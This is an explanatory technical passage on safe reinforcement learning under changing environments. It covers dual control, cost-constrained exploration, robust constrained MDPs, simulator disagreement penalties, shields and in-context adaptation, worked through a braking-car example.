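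### Acting and learning at once

In a series of papers that began in 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum called this problem *dual control*. A controller's action directs the system towards its goal and, at the same time, produces information about the system. The best action takes both effects into account. In modern notation, the value of a belief $b$ is

$$V(b)=\max_a\Big\{r(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(b')\big]\Big\}$$

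where $r(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $b'$ is the belief after the agent has seen the result of action $a$. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be best if it leads to a more useful belief.

Suppose the car in the two-road example estimates a 10% chance that the road is slippery. A fast trip on the dry road earns 1 unit more than a slow one, and a collision loses 100 units. If the car will make only one trip, driving fast has an expected value of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 units relative to driving slowly, so the car should drive slowly. But if 1,000 trips remain on the same road, the car can learn from one fast trip how to make the others. Ignoring discounting, trying it is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 100 = 890 units. If the road will change after ten trips, trying it is worth 9 − 10 = −1 unit, so the car should keep driving slowly.

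Information is therefore worth less when the environment changes often, because it soon goes out of date. Dual control alone also does not make an agent safe. In the calculation, the car accepts a 10% chance of a collision when 1,000 trips are left, because the expected gain is large. A designer who finds that risk unacceptable has to add a constraint. Solving the equation exactly is also rarely practical, since the agent would have to plan for every belief it might come to hold.

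### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Many learning algorithms explore through *optimism*, which means they assume a high reward wherever they have little data, so that the agent tries those actions. Assuming a low safety cost in the same way would be dangerous, because the agent could then try unsafe actions. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) is therefore optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

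Their agent learns in episodes of $H$ steps and must keep its expected total cost per episode at or below a limit $d$. For each state $s$ and action $a$, it uses a pessimistic cost:

$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+\beta_c(s,a)+H\,\beta_P(s,a)$$

Here $\hat c$ is the average cost measured so far, $\beta_c$ allows for error in that average, and $\beta_P$ allows for error in the estimated dynamics. Both allowances shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ visits. The agent adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried. It then looks for the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit, and it may choose the most favourable dynamics that fit the data. The algorithm's full name includes "doubly optimistic" because of the bonus and this choice of dynamics.

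At first the allowances may be so large that no policy passes. DOPE therefore starts with a baseline policy whose cost $d_b$ is known to be below the limit $d$. Once the agent has estimated the baseline's cost precisely enough, the search has a solution and exploration can begin. With high probability, every policy the agent then uses meets the limit.

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on small problems, including a three-state example and a media-streaming task with a buffer of up to 20 packets. It never violated the cost limit in either. An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, was also safe but so pessimistic that it kept using the baseline policy for long periods. A third method, which was not pessimistic about cost, learned fastest in the streaming task but violated the limit.

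DOPE's limit applies to expected cost, so it doesn't refute the impossibility argument. As Liaw and Plaut note, an agent that knows a safe policy with expected cost below the limit can take unknown actions with a small probability, provided that the harm in any one step is bounded. The car that kept within its limit of 0.001 collisions per trip by driving fast on one trip in twenty could explore this way. It would meet an obstacle at 25 m/s about once in 1,000 trips, and on the slippery road it would learn that the road is slippery by hitting the obstacle.

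### The price of a thin safety margin

The room below the limit, $\Delta = d - d_b$, is the baseline's safety margin. If the slow policy itself had a cost of 0.0009, the car could make only about one trip in 190 at 25 m/s. A thin margin also makes it harder to establish that the baseline is safe. Suppose the cost of a trip lies between 0 and 1, and the agent wants 99% confidence that the true average is no more than $\Delta$ above the measured one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, it needs at most

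$$n=\frac{\ln 100}{2\Delta^2}$$

trips. This is about 230 for a margin of 0.1 and 23,000 for a margin of 0.01. A margin ten times thinner requires a hundred times as much data.

The same square appears in DOPE, where the initial baseline phase lasts a number of episodes proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, up to logarithmic factors. But in the experiments, baselines closer to the limit led to slightly lower regret, probably because they collected more reward while the agent was using them. The bound may therefore overstate how much a thin margin hurts performance in practice.

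In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of guarantee to problems with very many states. They assume that the dynamics and rewards have a known linear structure and that the agent has a policy with a positive safety margin. The agent uses this policy only while its uncertainty about the policy's safety exceeds half the margin. In the single-step version of the problem, the number of rounds in which the agent uses this policy grows only with the logarithm of the total number of rounds, but again in proportion to $1/\Delta^2$.

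Better algorithms can't remove this dependence altogether. Kitamura and colleagues cite a result that, in single-step problems, any algorithm that is safe in every round can have regret of at least order $1/\Delta^2$. Existing safe algorithms also have a regret term of order $\sqrt{K}/\Delta$ over $K$ episodes, and it is not known whether the margin has to appear in that term. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) find that thin margins require more data even after training on related tasks.

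An agent can still break safety limits in results that claim "zero violation". For Kitamura and colleagues, the term means that the policy meets the limit in expectation in every episode, so the actual total in a single episode can still break it. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), violations are zero only after an estimation phase, during which the agent may break the limits by a bounded amount. That may be acceptable in a simulator or a low-risk setting, but a car could have a serious accident during this phase.

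DOPE and the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues also assume that the environment stays the same while the agent learns. A change can reduce the margin just when the agent needs new data. At 15 m/s, the car stops in 14.3 m on the dry road, with almost 26 m to spare. On the slippery road, it stops in 38.2 m, with less than 2 m to spare. If its margin in expected cost shrank in the same proportion, it would need about 200 times as much data to confirm that its cautious policy was still safe.

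## Robust policies that are safe without adapting

A designer can choose, before deployment, a policy that is safe in every environment the agent might meet. Such a policy is *robust*, and the set of environments in which it must be safe is the *uncertainty set*. The agent then doesn't need to explore after every change, so exploration and safety don't conflict. If the uncertainty set contains every road with friction between 0.2 and 0.8, the car never drives faster than 12.5 m/s.

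### Planning for the worst case

An ordinary CMDP has one set of dynamics $P$. A *robust CMDP* has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics, and Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fuz-RL*, define the problem as follows (in slightly different notation):

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ J_c(\pi,P)\le d$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected discounted reward and cost. The policy must keep its expected cost within the limit even under the dynamics in the set that make that cost highest. The best policy that does so is the one with the highest expected reward under the dynamics that make its reward lowest. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* that these two worst cases can differ. For example, a car may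 have the most collisions on an empty icy road but the longest journeys on a congested dry one. The formula then uses the policy's collisions on the icy road and its journey time on the congested road.

Designers usually build the set around a *nominal model*, a best guess such as a simulator, and include all dynamics within a chosen distance of it.

### Rectangular sets

Theorists describe the worst case as the choice of an imaginary opponent, *nature*, who picks the dynamics after seeing the policy. Finding nature's best choice can be very hard, so most algorithms assume that the set is *rectangular*:

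$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

This means that nature may choose the worst next-state probabilities for each state $s$ and action $a$ separately, whatever it chooses elsewhere. The worst expected cost from a state, $V_c(s)$, then follows from the worst expected costs of the states that come next. For a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$,

$$V_c(s)=c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_c(s')$$

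A computer can start with a guess for every $V_c(s)$, apply the equation to each state in turn and repeat until the values converge. Each step needs only a small search over $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. According to Ganguly and colleagues, even evaluating a single policy is NP-hard without an assumption of this kind.

The rectangularity assumption can overstate the danger when one hidden quantity affects many states. Suppose a van drives past a wall on its left and later past a wall on its right, in a steady crosswind from one side or the other. The wind pushes the van into the wall it blows toward with probability 0.01 and does no harm at the other wall, so the risk per trip is 0.01 for either wind direction. A rectangular set also allows the wind to reverse between the walls and endanger the van at both, which raises the worst-case risk to about 0.02. A designer who relies on that figure may reject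 a policy that is safe in either steady wind.

In the braking example, rectangularity makes no difference to the worst case because the lowest friction is the worst one in every state. It matters more for uncertainty sets built from statistical estimates. The worst case can then combine the bad end of every margin of error, although independent errors would rarely all be unfavorable at once.

### When a price on harm fails

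Many algorithms for ordinary CMDPs use the *Lagrangian method*, which turns the constraint into a price $\lambda$ on cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

An ordinary CMDP has only one set of dynamics, so the formula omits $P$. The algorithm improves the policy for the current Lagrange multiplier, then raises the multiplier if the cost is above the limit and lowers it if the cost is below. This works well under *strong duality*, which means that with the right multiplier, the highest value of $L$ equals the highest reward available within the limit. Ordinary CMDPs have this property if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). In a robust CMDP, the worst dynamics change with the policy, so the usual proof does not apply.

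*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample with two states, which we can picture as work and maintenance. Each step at work earns a reward of 1, but the agent must spend a minimum amount of time in maintenance. At work, the agent can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. After one step of maintenance, the agent returns to work. The discount factor is 0.5.

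Suppose the agent must spend a discounted total of at least 0.2 steps in maintenance. The best policy tries to leave with probability 8/9 and has a worst-case reward of 1.5. The Lagrangian method searches for the right weight on maintenance, but no weight leads it to this policy. Below a weight of about 2.45, the best response is never to leave, which violates the requirement. Above it, the best response is always to try to leave, which gives more maintenance than necessary and a reward of only 1.45.

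The published example sets the requirement at 1, which no policy can meet because the maximum is 2/9. With a reachable requirement of 0.2, the optimal value of the dual problem is 1.509 by the paper's formulas, 0.6% above the true optimum. Strong duality therefore fails here, but the gap is small, and Ma and colleagues note that a Lagrangian algorithm may still converge when there is a gap. An agent could also close the gap in this example by picking one of the two extreme policies at random before it starts.

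### Algorithms that don't need a price

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* (RRPO), the algorithm that Ma and colleagues propose, works on the constraints directly. It keeps a target for the reward, and at each iteration it evaluates the policy's worst-case reward and costs. Then it does one of three things:

1. If the policy violates a safety constraint by more than a small tolerance, RRPO changes the policy to reduce that violation.
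2. If the policy meets the safety constraints but its reward is too far below the target, RRPO changes the policy to raise the reward.
3. If the policy passes both checks, RRPO saves it and sets the target to its reward.

An earlier algorithm, CRPO, also switches between improving reward and satisfying constraints but keeps no target, so it can oscillate near the limit and drift away from the best safe policy. In a small grid world, RRPO learned a longer path that stayed safe when the world became slippery after training, while CRPO learned the shortest path, which ran close to the hazards.

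Ganguly and colleagues propose a method called RNPG. It treats the objective as something to minimise, such as journey time, and divides it by a large constant. At each update it compares this number with the largest constraint violation and reduces whichever is greater. An older method, EPIRC-PGS, fixes a target for the objective, looks for a policy that meets it and then adjusts the target by binary search. Their guarantees differ in how many policy updates they need to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy:

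| Method | Updates needed | Guarantee for the worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| EPIRC-PGS | order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, with an extra factor for the binary search | exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ |
| RNPG, safety margin known | order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | meets the limit |
| RNPG, safety margin unknown | order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ |
| RRPO | order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, down to an error that never disappears | may exceed the limit by an amount that grows with the uncertainty set |

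Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many updates with a method of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, and 10,000 times as many with one of order $\varepsilon^{-4}$. Each update also requires a worst-case evaluation, which takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples for common rectangular sets. In four small test problems, EPIRC-PGS took two to six times as long as RNPG.

The first version of RRPO's proof left out the size of the uncertainty set. The corrected version adds an error proportional to that size, so the guarantee is weakest when the designer is most uncertain, which is when a robust policy would be most useful. RNPG's proof assumes that any outcome that is impossible in the nominal model is also impossible in every environment in the set. If the car's nominal model has no wheel lock, for example, the proof doesn't cover roads on which the wheels can lock.

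### Safe on average over simulators

Engineers who train robots in simulation more often use *domain randomisation*, which is simpler. They run many simulators with different values for friction, mass or motor strength, drawn at random, and train one policy on all of them. With $N$ simulators $f_1,\dots,f_N$, the natural way to add a cost limit is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_c(\pi,f_i)\le d$$

This limits the average over simulators, so a low cost in some can offset a high cost in others. Suppose the car trains on twenty simulated roads, nineteen with $\mu=0.8$ and one with $\mu=0.3$. At 25 m/s, its expected cost is zero on the dry roads and, as before, 0.02 on the slippery one. The average is 0.001, equal to the limit from the earlier example. If the real road is the slippery one, the expected cost is twenty times the limit.

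The average can also mislead when every simulator is nearly right. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the agent makes a single choice that leads either to a state with both reward and cost or to a state with neither. In one version, a bold action leads to the costly state 55% of the time in every simulator and a cautious action 50% of the time. The real figures are 60% and 55%, and the cost limit corresponds to 55%. Domain randomisation selects the bold action because it earns more reward and appears to meet the limit exactly, but in reality only the cautious action meets it.

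### How SPiDR adds disagreement to the cost

SPiDR keeps domain randomisation and adds a charge for uncertainty. It starts from a bound on the cost in the real environment $f^*$:

$$J_c(\pi,f^*)\le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[J_c(\pi,f_i)\big]}_{\text{average cost in simulation}}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[D(f_i,f^*)\big]$$

$D$ is the Wasserstein distance between a simulator's predicted next states and the real ones, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. $L$ is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma=0.99$, reflects how small errors at each step can build up over a long run.

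Nobody can measure $D$ before deployment, since it depends on the real environment. SPiDR replaces it with the disagreement among simulators. At each training step, one simulator moves the agent forward while $n$ others predict the next state from the same state and action. The *disagreement* $v(s,a)$ is the variance of these predictions, added up over all components of the state. The cost then becomes

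$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight of the penalty. The agent must keep this larger cost within the original limit $d$, and any standard algorithm for CMDPs can do the training.

Suppose the car brakes fully from 25 m/s. After one second, a simulator with $\mu=0.8$ predicts a speed of 17.2 m/s and one with $\mu=0.3$ predicts 22.1 m/s, so the variance in speed is about 6. If the car brakes at 0.2 g instead, both predict 23.0 m/s and the variance is zero. The penalty discourages policies that rely on hard braking, so the car learns to drive more slowly.

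The safety theorem bounds the expected cost in the real environment by $d$ if the penalty is at least as large as the true gap between simulation and reality. A second theorem bounds this gap, with high probability, by a multiple of $v$ plus some correction terms. Adding simulators shrinks some of these terms, but one term depends on how far reality lies from the simulators as a group. If all the simulators share the same error, their predictions can match each other and still be wrong. The theory also assumes that the expected cost changes smoothly with the state. This assumption fits the car poorly unless its braking is somewhat random, because one extra metre can turn a safe stop into a collision.

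As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation and tested them on two robots. One was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The other was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot that had to follow speed commands without moving any joint into the outermost 25% of its range. They ran five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. SPiDR met the cost limit on both robots. Ordinary domain randomisation met it in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality.

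SPiDR completed every Go1 trial without a fall. RAMU, an earlier robust method, followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8% of trials and fell in the rest. The comparison may be unfair because RAMU trained on a single nominal simulator and might do better with domain randomisation. On the race car, SPiDR also outperformed domain randomisation at the task itself, because its slower policies didn't overshoot the goal.

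Simpler remedies did not work. On the real race car, training with a stricter cost limit, even a limit of zero, still left the cost too high. In a simulated version of the task, widening the range of throttle values from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make domain randomisation safe. In another test, the methods were trained on a simple model of the car and tested on one with tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. Only SPiDR met the limit, so disagreement between simulators can be a useful warning even when every simulator leaves something out.

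These results are encouraging, but ten trials are too few to rule out rare failures. A policy that falls in one run out of ten would still complete ten runs without a fall about 35% of the time. SPiDR also depends on the choice of $\lambda$. The SPiDR paper recommends starting with a large value on the real robot and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the limit. The first run is safe only if the starting value is large enough, and choosing that value requires a good idea of how accurate the simulators are.

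### Shields for uncertain probabilities

The designer can also build the uncertainty set into a safety filter, or shield, that constrains the agent while it learns. Earlier shields for random environments mostly required exact transition probabilities. The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) needs only a set of possible transition probabilities. It limits the probability that the agent ever breaks a rule, such as "never leave the road".

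The shield begins with a budget equal to the permitted probability, say 1%. Before each action, the agent assigns each possible next state its own budget, which must be at least the worst-case risk of the safest policy from that state. The shield permits the action only if the worst-case average of these budgets is no more than the current budget. For example, suppose a turning leads to an icy stretch with a probability of at most 5%, the safest policy there has a 10% risk, and all other outcomes are free of risk. Taking the turning requires a budget of 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%, so the shield allows it. If the probability of ice could be as high as 20%, the turning would require 2% and the shield would block it.

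Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe in every environment in the set. They also prove that, under further conditions, for every safe policy, the shield permits some policy that earns almost as much. They build their sets from data by counting how often each transition occurred and calculating a range that contains its true probability with a chosen confidence. If a car brakes 100 times without skidding, a simple estimate of the skid probability is zero, but a 95% interval of this kind extends to 3.6%. After 10,000 stops without a skid, it extends to only 0.04%.

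In tests on media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields built from simple estimates often fell short with small or moderate amounts of data. But in a slippery version of Pac-Man, the ranges from small samples were so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. The experiments support the proof, but they are not a demanding test of it because the researchers measured safety over only 15 episodes for each of three training runs.

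No amount of sampling can prove that a transition is impossible, so the method must be given either the set of possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities.

### The price of caution

A car that must be safe for every friction coefficient $\mu$ from 0.2 to 0.8 has to plan for 0.2 and keep to 12.5 m/s, even on a dry road where 25.1 m/s would be safe. Safe speed grows with the square root of friction, so planning for a quarter of the actual friction halves the speed. A 30 km journey on the dry road then takes 40 minutes instead of 20. If the car makes the journey once a day and the road is dry on 300 days a year, the lower speed adds 100 hours of driving a year.

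The loss is smaller on poor roads. At $\mu=0.3$, the robust car drives only 18% more slowly than it safely could. The overall loss depends entirely on the lowest friction in the set, even if that value occurs on only one day a year. If the designer could rule out values below 0.3, the daily journey would be about seven minutes shorter.

Wan and colleagues criticise worst-case methods for producing overly conservative policies. Their method, Fuz-RL, sorts the possible dynamics into layers by distance from the nominal model and learns a weight for each combination of layers. They prove that this is equivalent to a robust CMDP, provided that the weighting still covers the worst case for both reward and cost. Under that condition, the policy must be as cautious as one from a worst-case method, although it may be easier to compute. A weighting that leaves out the worst case could allow a less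 cautious policy, but the equivalence would no longer guarantee its safety.

Caution doesn't always reduce performance this much. SPiDR lost little performance on the Go1, probably because a walking robot can follow its commands in many ways, some of which keep the joints well within their range. The car, however, can only shorten its stopping distance on a given road by driving more slowly.

### A change outside the set

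The guarantee holds only inside the set, with no margin beyond it. At $\mu=0.19$, a car driving at 12.5 m/s already needs 42 m to stop, so it hits an obstacle 40 m away. On ice with $\mu=0.1$, it needs 80 m and hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, or 32 km/h. A car that had planned only for dry roads would hit it at more than 23 m/s, so the robust policy still makes the collision less severe.

The set can also omit the quantity that changes, such as the slope of the road. On a 10% downhill slope, gravity cancels about half of the braking force available at $\mu=0.2$, so the car again needs 80 m to stop, even though the friction is within the range the designer considered.

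One reply is to widen the set. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective*, study policies trained in several known environments and used in a new one without any data from it. If the new environment lies within the set, the worst-case reward is a lower bound on the reward in the new environment. A designer who knows nothing about the new environment can make the set large enough to contain every possible one. Zhang and colleagues accept that this is over-conservative but argue that it still prevents severe outcomes. For the car, including $\mu=0.1$ would reduce the speed to 8.9 m/s, and including every value down to zero would prevent it from moving at all.

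The agent can also learn the set, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. This works for uncertainty about a fixed environment, but it may make things worse when the environment changes. After 10,000 stops on dry roads, the interval for the probability of skidding ends at 0.04%, so the set excludes a slippery road almost completely. More data from dry roads would lower that upper end further.

Data can therefore reduce the part of the set that covers error about the present environment, but not the part that allows for future change. Methods that update a model during operation shrink their sets as evidence arrives, and some adaptive controllers keep a robust set around their current estimate. In both cases, someone still has to decide how much the environment could change. A purely robust policy also gives no warning if that decision was wrong. On ice, the car continues at 12.5 m/s, and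 the error may not become apparent until the car can't avoid an obstacle.

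## Inferring new conditions from recent experience

A car with a robust policy drives at 12.5 m/s on every road because the policy does not use recent braking to estimate friction. The designer could let the car's neural network learn from this evidence by continuing to train it on the road. But in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that a deployed system may be unable to compute the updates, and that further training can erase behaviour the network learned earlier.

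Another group of methods freezes the network's parameters after training and gives it the agent's recent history as an input. The same network can then brake earlier when recent stopping distances were long and later when they were short. Some of these methods compute an explicit estimate of the context and pass it to the policy. Others give the whole history to one network, which learned during training how to respond to it.

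### Estimating the context explicitly

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used an explicit estimate of the conditions in *Rapid Motor Adaptation* to make a four-legged robot walk on unfamiliar ground. In simulation, where friction, payload and motor strength are known, they trained a policy that received a short numerical summary of these quantities. They then trained a second network to estimate this summary from the robot's recent states and actions, and used its estimate on the real robot. The method was designed to keep the robot walking and had no separate limit on cost.

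Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) added safety constraints in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*. A probabilistic model inferred the current dynamics from recent transitions. A planner then checked each plan against the constraints in several sampled futures.

### How a function encoder represents dynamics

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, combine an explicit estimate with a safety filter. They study simulated robots whose gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction take new values at the start of each episode. To describe the current dynamics, they use a *function encoder*, which predicts the next state as a weighted sum:

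$$\hat s_{t+1}=\sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\,g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The *basis functions* $g_i$ are neural networks that stay fixed after training. Only the coefficients $b_i$ depend on the current environment. The agent computes them by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and observed next states. This requires inverting a $k\times k$ matrix, so it remains fast even with many observations.

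As a simplified example, suppose one basis function predicts the car's speed after a second of full braking on the dry road ($\mu=0.8$) and another predicts it for the slippery road ($\mu=0.3$). From 25 m/s, they predict 17.2 and 22.1 m/s. On a road with $\mu=0.5$, the car's actual speed would be 20.1 m/s, which is 0.4 times the first prediction plus 0.6 times the second. Least squares, fitted to data from full braking at a few different speeds, would give the coefficients (0.4, 0.6), which describe the new road even though neither basis function was made for it.

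If the car brakes only at 0.2 g, both basis functions predict the same speed, and any coefficients that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. A function encoder therefore still needs data from informative actions. The weighted sum can also be inexact. At a brake command of 0.4 g, the coefficients (0.4, 0.6) predict a deceleration of 0.34 g on a road where the car would decelerate at the full 0.4 g. Better basis functions can reduce such errors.

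Kwon and colleagues trained the basis functions on 1,000 simulated episodes of 1,000 steps each. For each set of physical parameters, the training procedure computed the best coefficients and then adjusted the basis functions to reduce the remaining error. On data outside the training range, the predictions were about as accurate as those of networks that received the true parameters. The policy receives the coefficients together with the state, so it can act differently under different dynamics without retraining.

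### From a prediction to a safety filter

The shield needs a numerical safety margin $\nu$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the smallest permitted distance. A step has a cost of 1 if it leaves the margin at or below zero, and 0 otherwise.

Before each action, the shield makes a *pre-safety check*. It compares the current margin with an upper bound on how much the margin can shrink in one step. For example, if a robot must stay 0.2 m from obstacles and can move at most 0.05 m per step, no action can cause a violation from a distance of 0.3 m. The policy then acts without further checks. Otherwise, the shield does the following:

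1. It samples several candidate actions from the policy.
2. The function encoder predicts the next state for each of them.
3. The shield subtracts an allowance for prediction error from each predicted margin.
4. It picks at random among the actions with the highest positive scores. If no score is positive, it takes the action with the highest score.

The score in the third step is

$$\text{score}(a)=\nu(\text{predicted next state})-2L_\nu\Gamma_t$$

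where $\Gamma_t$ is a bound on the prediction error and $L_\nu$ is the most that the margin can change when the state changes by one unit. The factor 2 covers an error in the robot's own position and another in the obstacle's.

The bound $\Gamma_t$ comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to estimate how large the next one may be. For a permitted failure rate of 2% and 100 recorded errors, the basic version uses the second-largest error as the bound. It assumes that the order of the data does not matter, which is false when each state depends on the previous one. The shield therefore uses an adaptive version that adjusts the bound as new errors arrive.

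Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.2 m from an obstacle and an action is predicted to leave it 0.3 m away. With an error bound of 0.04 m, the score is 0.3 − 0.2 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.02, so the action passes. With a bound of 0.06 m, the score is −0.02, so the shield searches for another action.

The shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead, because prediction errors build up over longer periods. This can be enough for a slow robot but not for the car. With 0.1-second steps, the car covers 2.5 m per step at 25 m/s. A shield that measured only the distance to the obstacle would intervene in the last few metres, when no action could prevent the collision. The designer would have to define the margin as the distance that would remain if the car braked to a full stop. That margin depends on friction, so an error in the friction estimate would also affect the pre-safety check.

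Kwon and colleagues also change how they train the policy, with *safety-regularised optimisation*. In each state, this method penalises an action by the share of the policy's expected future cost that comes from that action and similar ones. The share lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty is easier to scale than the cost itself. If the policy never incurs cost, the penalty is zero and the objective is the ordinary reward. But an action's share is also small if the policy rarely chooses it, so the method can encourage the agent to try neglected actions, which may be unsafe.

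### What the shield guarantees

The main theorem limits the long-run fraction of steps that have a cost:

$$\text{cost rate}\le\delta+\bar\epsilon\,(1-\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate of the error bound, and $\bar\epsilon$ is the long-run fraction of steps at which no action passes the check. If at least one action passes at every step, the cost rate is at most $\delta$. If $\delta=2\%$ and $\bar\epsilon=5\%$, it is at most 6.9%.

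The theorem assumes that the prediction error stays within $\Gamma_t$ at least 98% of the time. This may be harder to achieve for the chosen actions than for typical ones. When the shield picks the actions with the highest predicted margins, it tends to favour ones with overly optimistic predictions.

Even a cost rate of 2% allows 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. RCPO, the safe-RL algorithm that the method builds on, had a cost rate below 2% without the shield in five of eight robot-task combinations. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the method's value than the theorem is.

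### Results against six safe-RL algorithms

Kwon and colleagues tested a simple point robot and a simulated car in four tasks: reaching a goal, pressing a button, pushing an object and driving in a circle. During training, they multiplied the physical parameters by factors between 0.3 and 1.7. For testing, they used factors outside this range, between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and more obstacles. They trained each method three times and tested each policy on 100 episodes.

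All six baselines (PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO, CPO, CUP, Saute and USL) received the true physical parameters, whereas the new method had to infer them. Even so, the shield and the new training objective together balanced reward and cost better than the baselines, both in training and outside the training range. CPO and Saute also kept costs low outside that range but earned less reward.

The baselines performed noticeably worse when the parameters varied than when they stayed fixed, even though the algorithms received the true values as input after every change. A policy with a perfect estimate of friction still has to learn how to act under each combination of parameters.

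The results were less uniform in a more detailed test, in which the researchers combined the shield and the new objective with RCPO and varied the number of sampled actions from 5 to 50. The cost rate was lower than with RCPO alone in 19 of 32 combinations of robot, task and sample size. For the point robot in the circle task, it fell from 2.47% to 1.38% with five samples, but in the button task it rose from 1.69% to 2.43%. More samples did not reliably help, which the researchers attribute partly to prediction errors.

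The shield made a much larger difference where the original policy was poor. With PPO-Lagrangian, the point robot had a cost rate of 13.4% in the circle task. With the new objective and 20 sampled actions, the rate fell to 2.0%, and the reward fell by only 7%. The full safety check ran on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. All these experiments were in simulation.

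### Giving the network the whole history

*In-context adaptation* can use information about both friction and the location of a hidden obstacle that the agent hit ten minutes ago, whereas a function encoder can represent the friction but not the obstacle's location. A sequence model, usually a transformer, receives the current state together with the earlier states, actions, rewards and costs, which may span many episodes of the same task. The network's parameters stay fixed, but its choice of action can change as the history grows.

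Moeini and colleagues also give the network the *cost budget*, the total cost that the user permits in one episode. The network receives the remaining budget at every step, so a user can ask for more cautious behaviour without retraining it. Their method, called SCARED, trains the network on many tasks and aims to solve

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[G_c(\tau_k)\big]\le\delta\ \text{ for every } k$$

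where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $G(\tau_k)$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ are the total reward and cost of episode $k$, and $\delta$ is the budget. The limit applies to every episode, including the first, in which the agent knows least about the task.

An ordinary Lagrangian method could use a separate multiplier for each episode's cost, but the designer would have to fix the number of episodes in advance. The multipliers for late episodes would also receive fewer updates, which makes training unstable. With a single multiplier for all episodes, low-cost episodes can offset one that exceeds the limit. For example, if the limit is 10 per episode and three episodes have expected costs of 16, 8 and 6, the total is 30, exactly three times the limit, so the total penalty is zero even though the first episode is far over.

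SCARED uses a single price $\lambda$ but charges only for the excess in each episode:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k}G(\tau_k)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\ \mathbb{E}[G_c(\tau_k)]-\delta\big)$$

In the example, the penalty is now $6\lambda$, and staying under budget in later episodes cannot offset it. $\lambda$ increases while the worst episode is over budget. This kind of objective is an *exact penalty*, because a finite $\lambda$ is enough to make the best policy under the penalised objective meet the constraint exactly.

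Moeini and colleagues prove that the fixed points of this procedure correspond to the best policies within the budget. The proof assumes strong duality, which can fail in robust CMDPs. It doesn't show that a neural network will reach such a point in training, or that it will stay within the budget in tasks unlike the training tasks.

### Tests outside the training range

The simplest test, SafeDarkRoom, uses a grid, for instance 9 × 9 squares with 25 obstacles. The agent sees its own position but not the goal or the obstacles, and each step onto an obstacle costs 1. Two further tests use a simulated point robot and car without distance sensors. The last two use simulated running robots called HalfCheetah and Ant, with a velocity that differs between tasks.

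Many earlier tests of in-context learning placed goals at random and reserved some positions for testing. Moeini and colleagues compare this to training on the black squares of a chessboard and testing on the white ones, where the agent can succeed by interpolating between familiar goals. They therefore placed goals and obstacles mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing. The test for the running robots was easier because the new velocities fell within the training range.

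SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in all five environments. Its reward also rose when the budget was raised, and the highest cost of any episode followed the budget closely. Two meta-learning methods that update the policy itself did not respond to the budget in this way.

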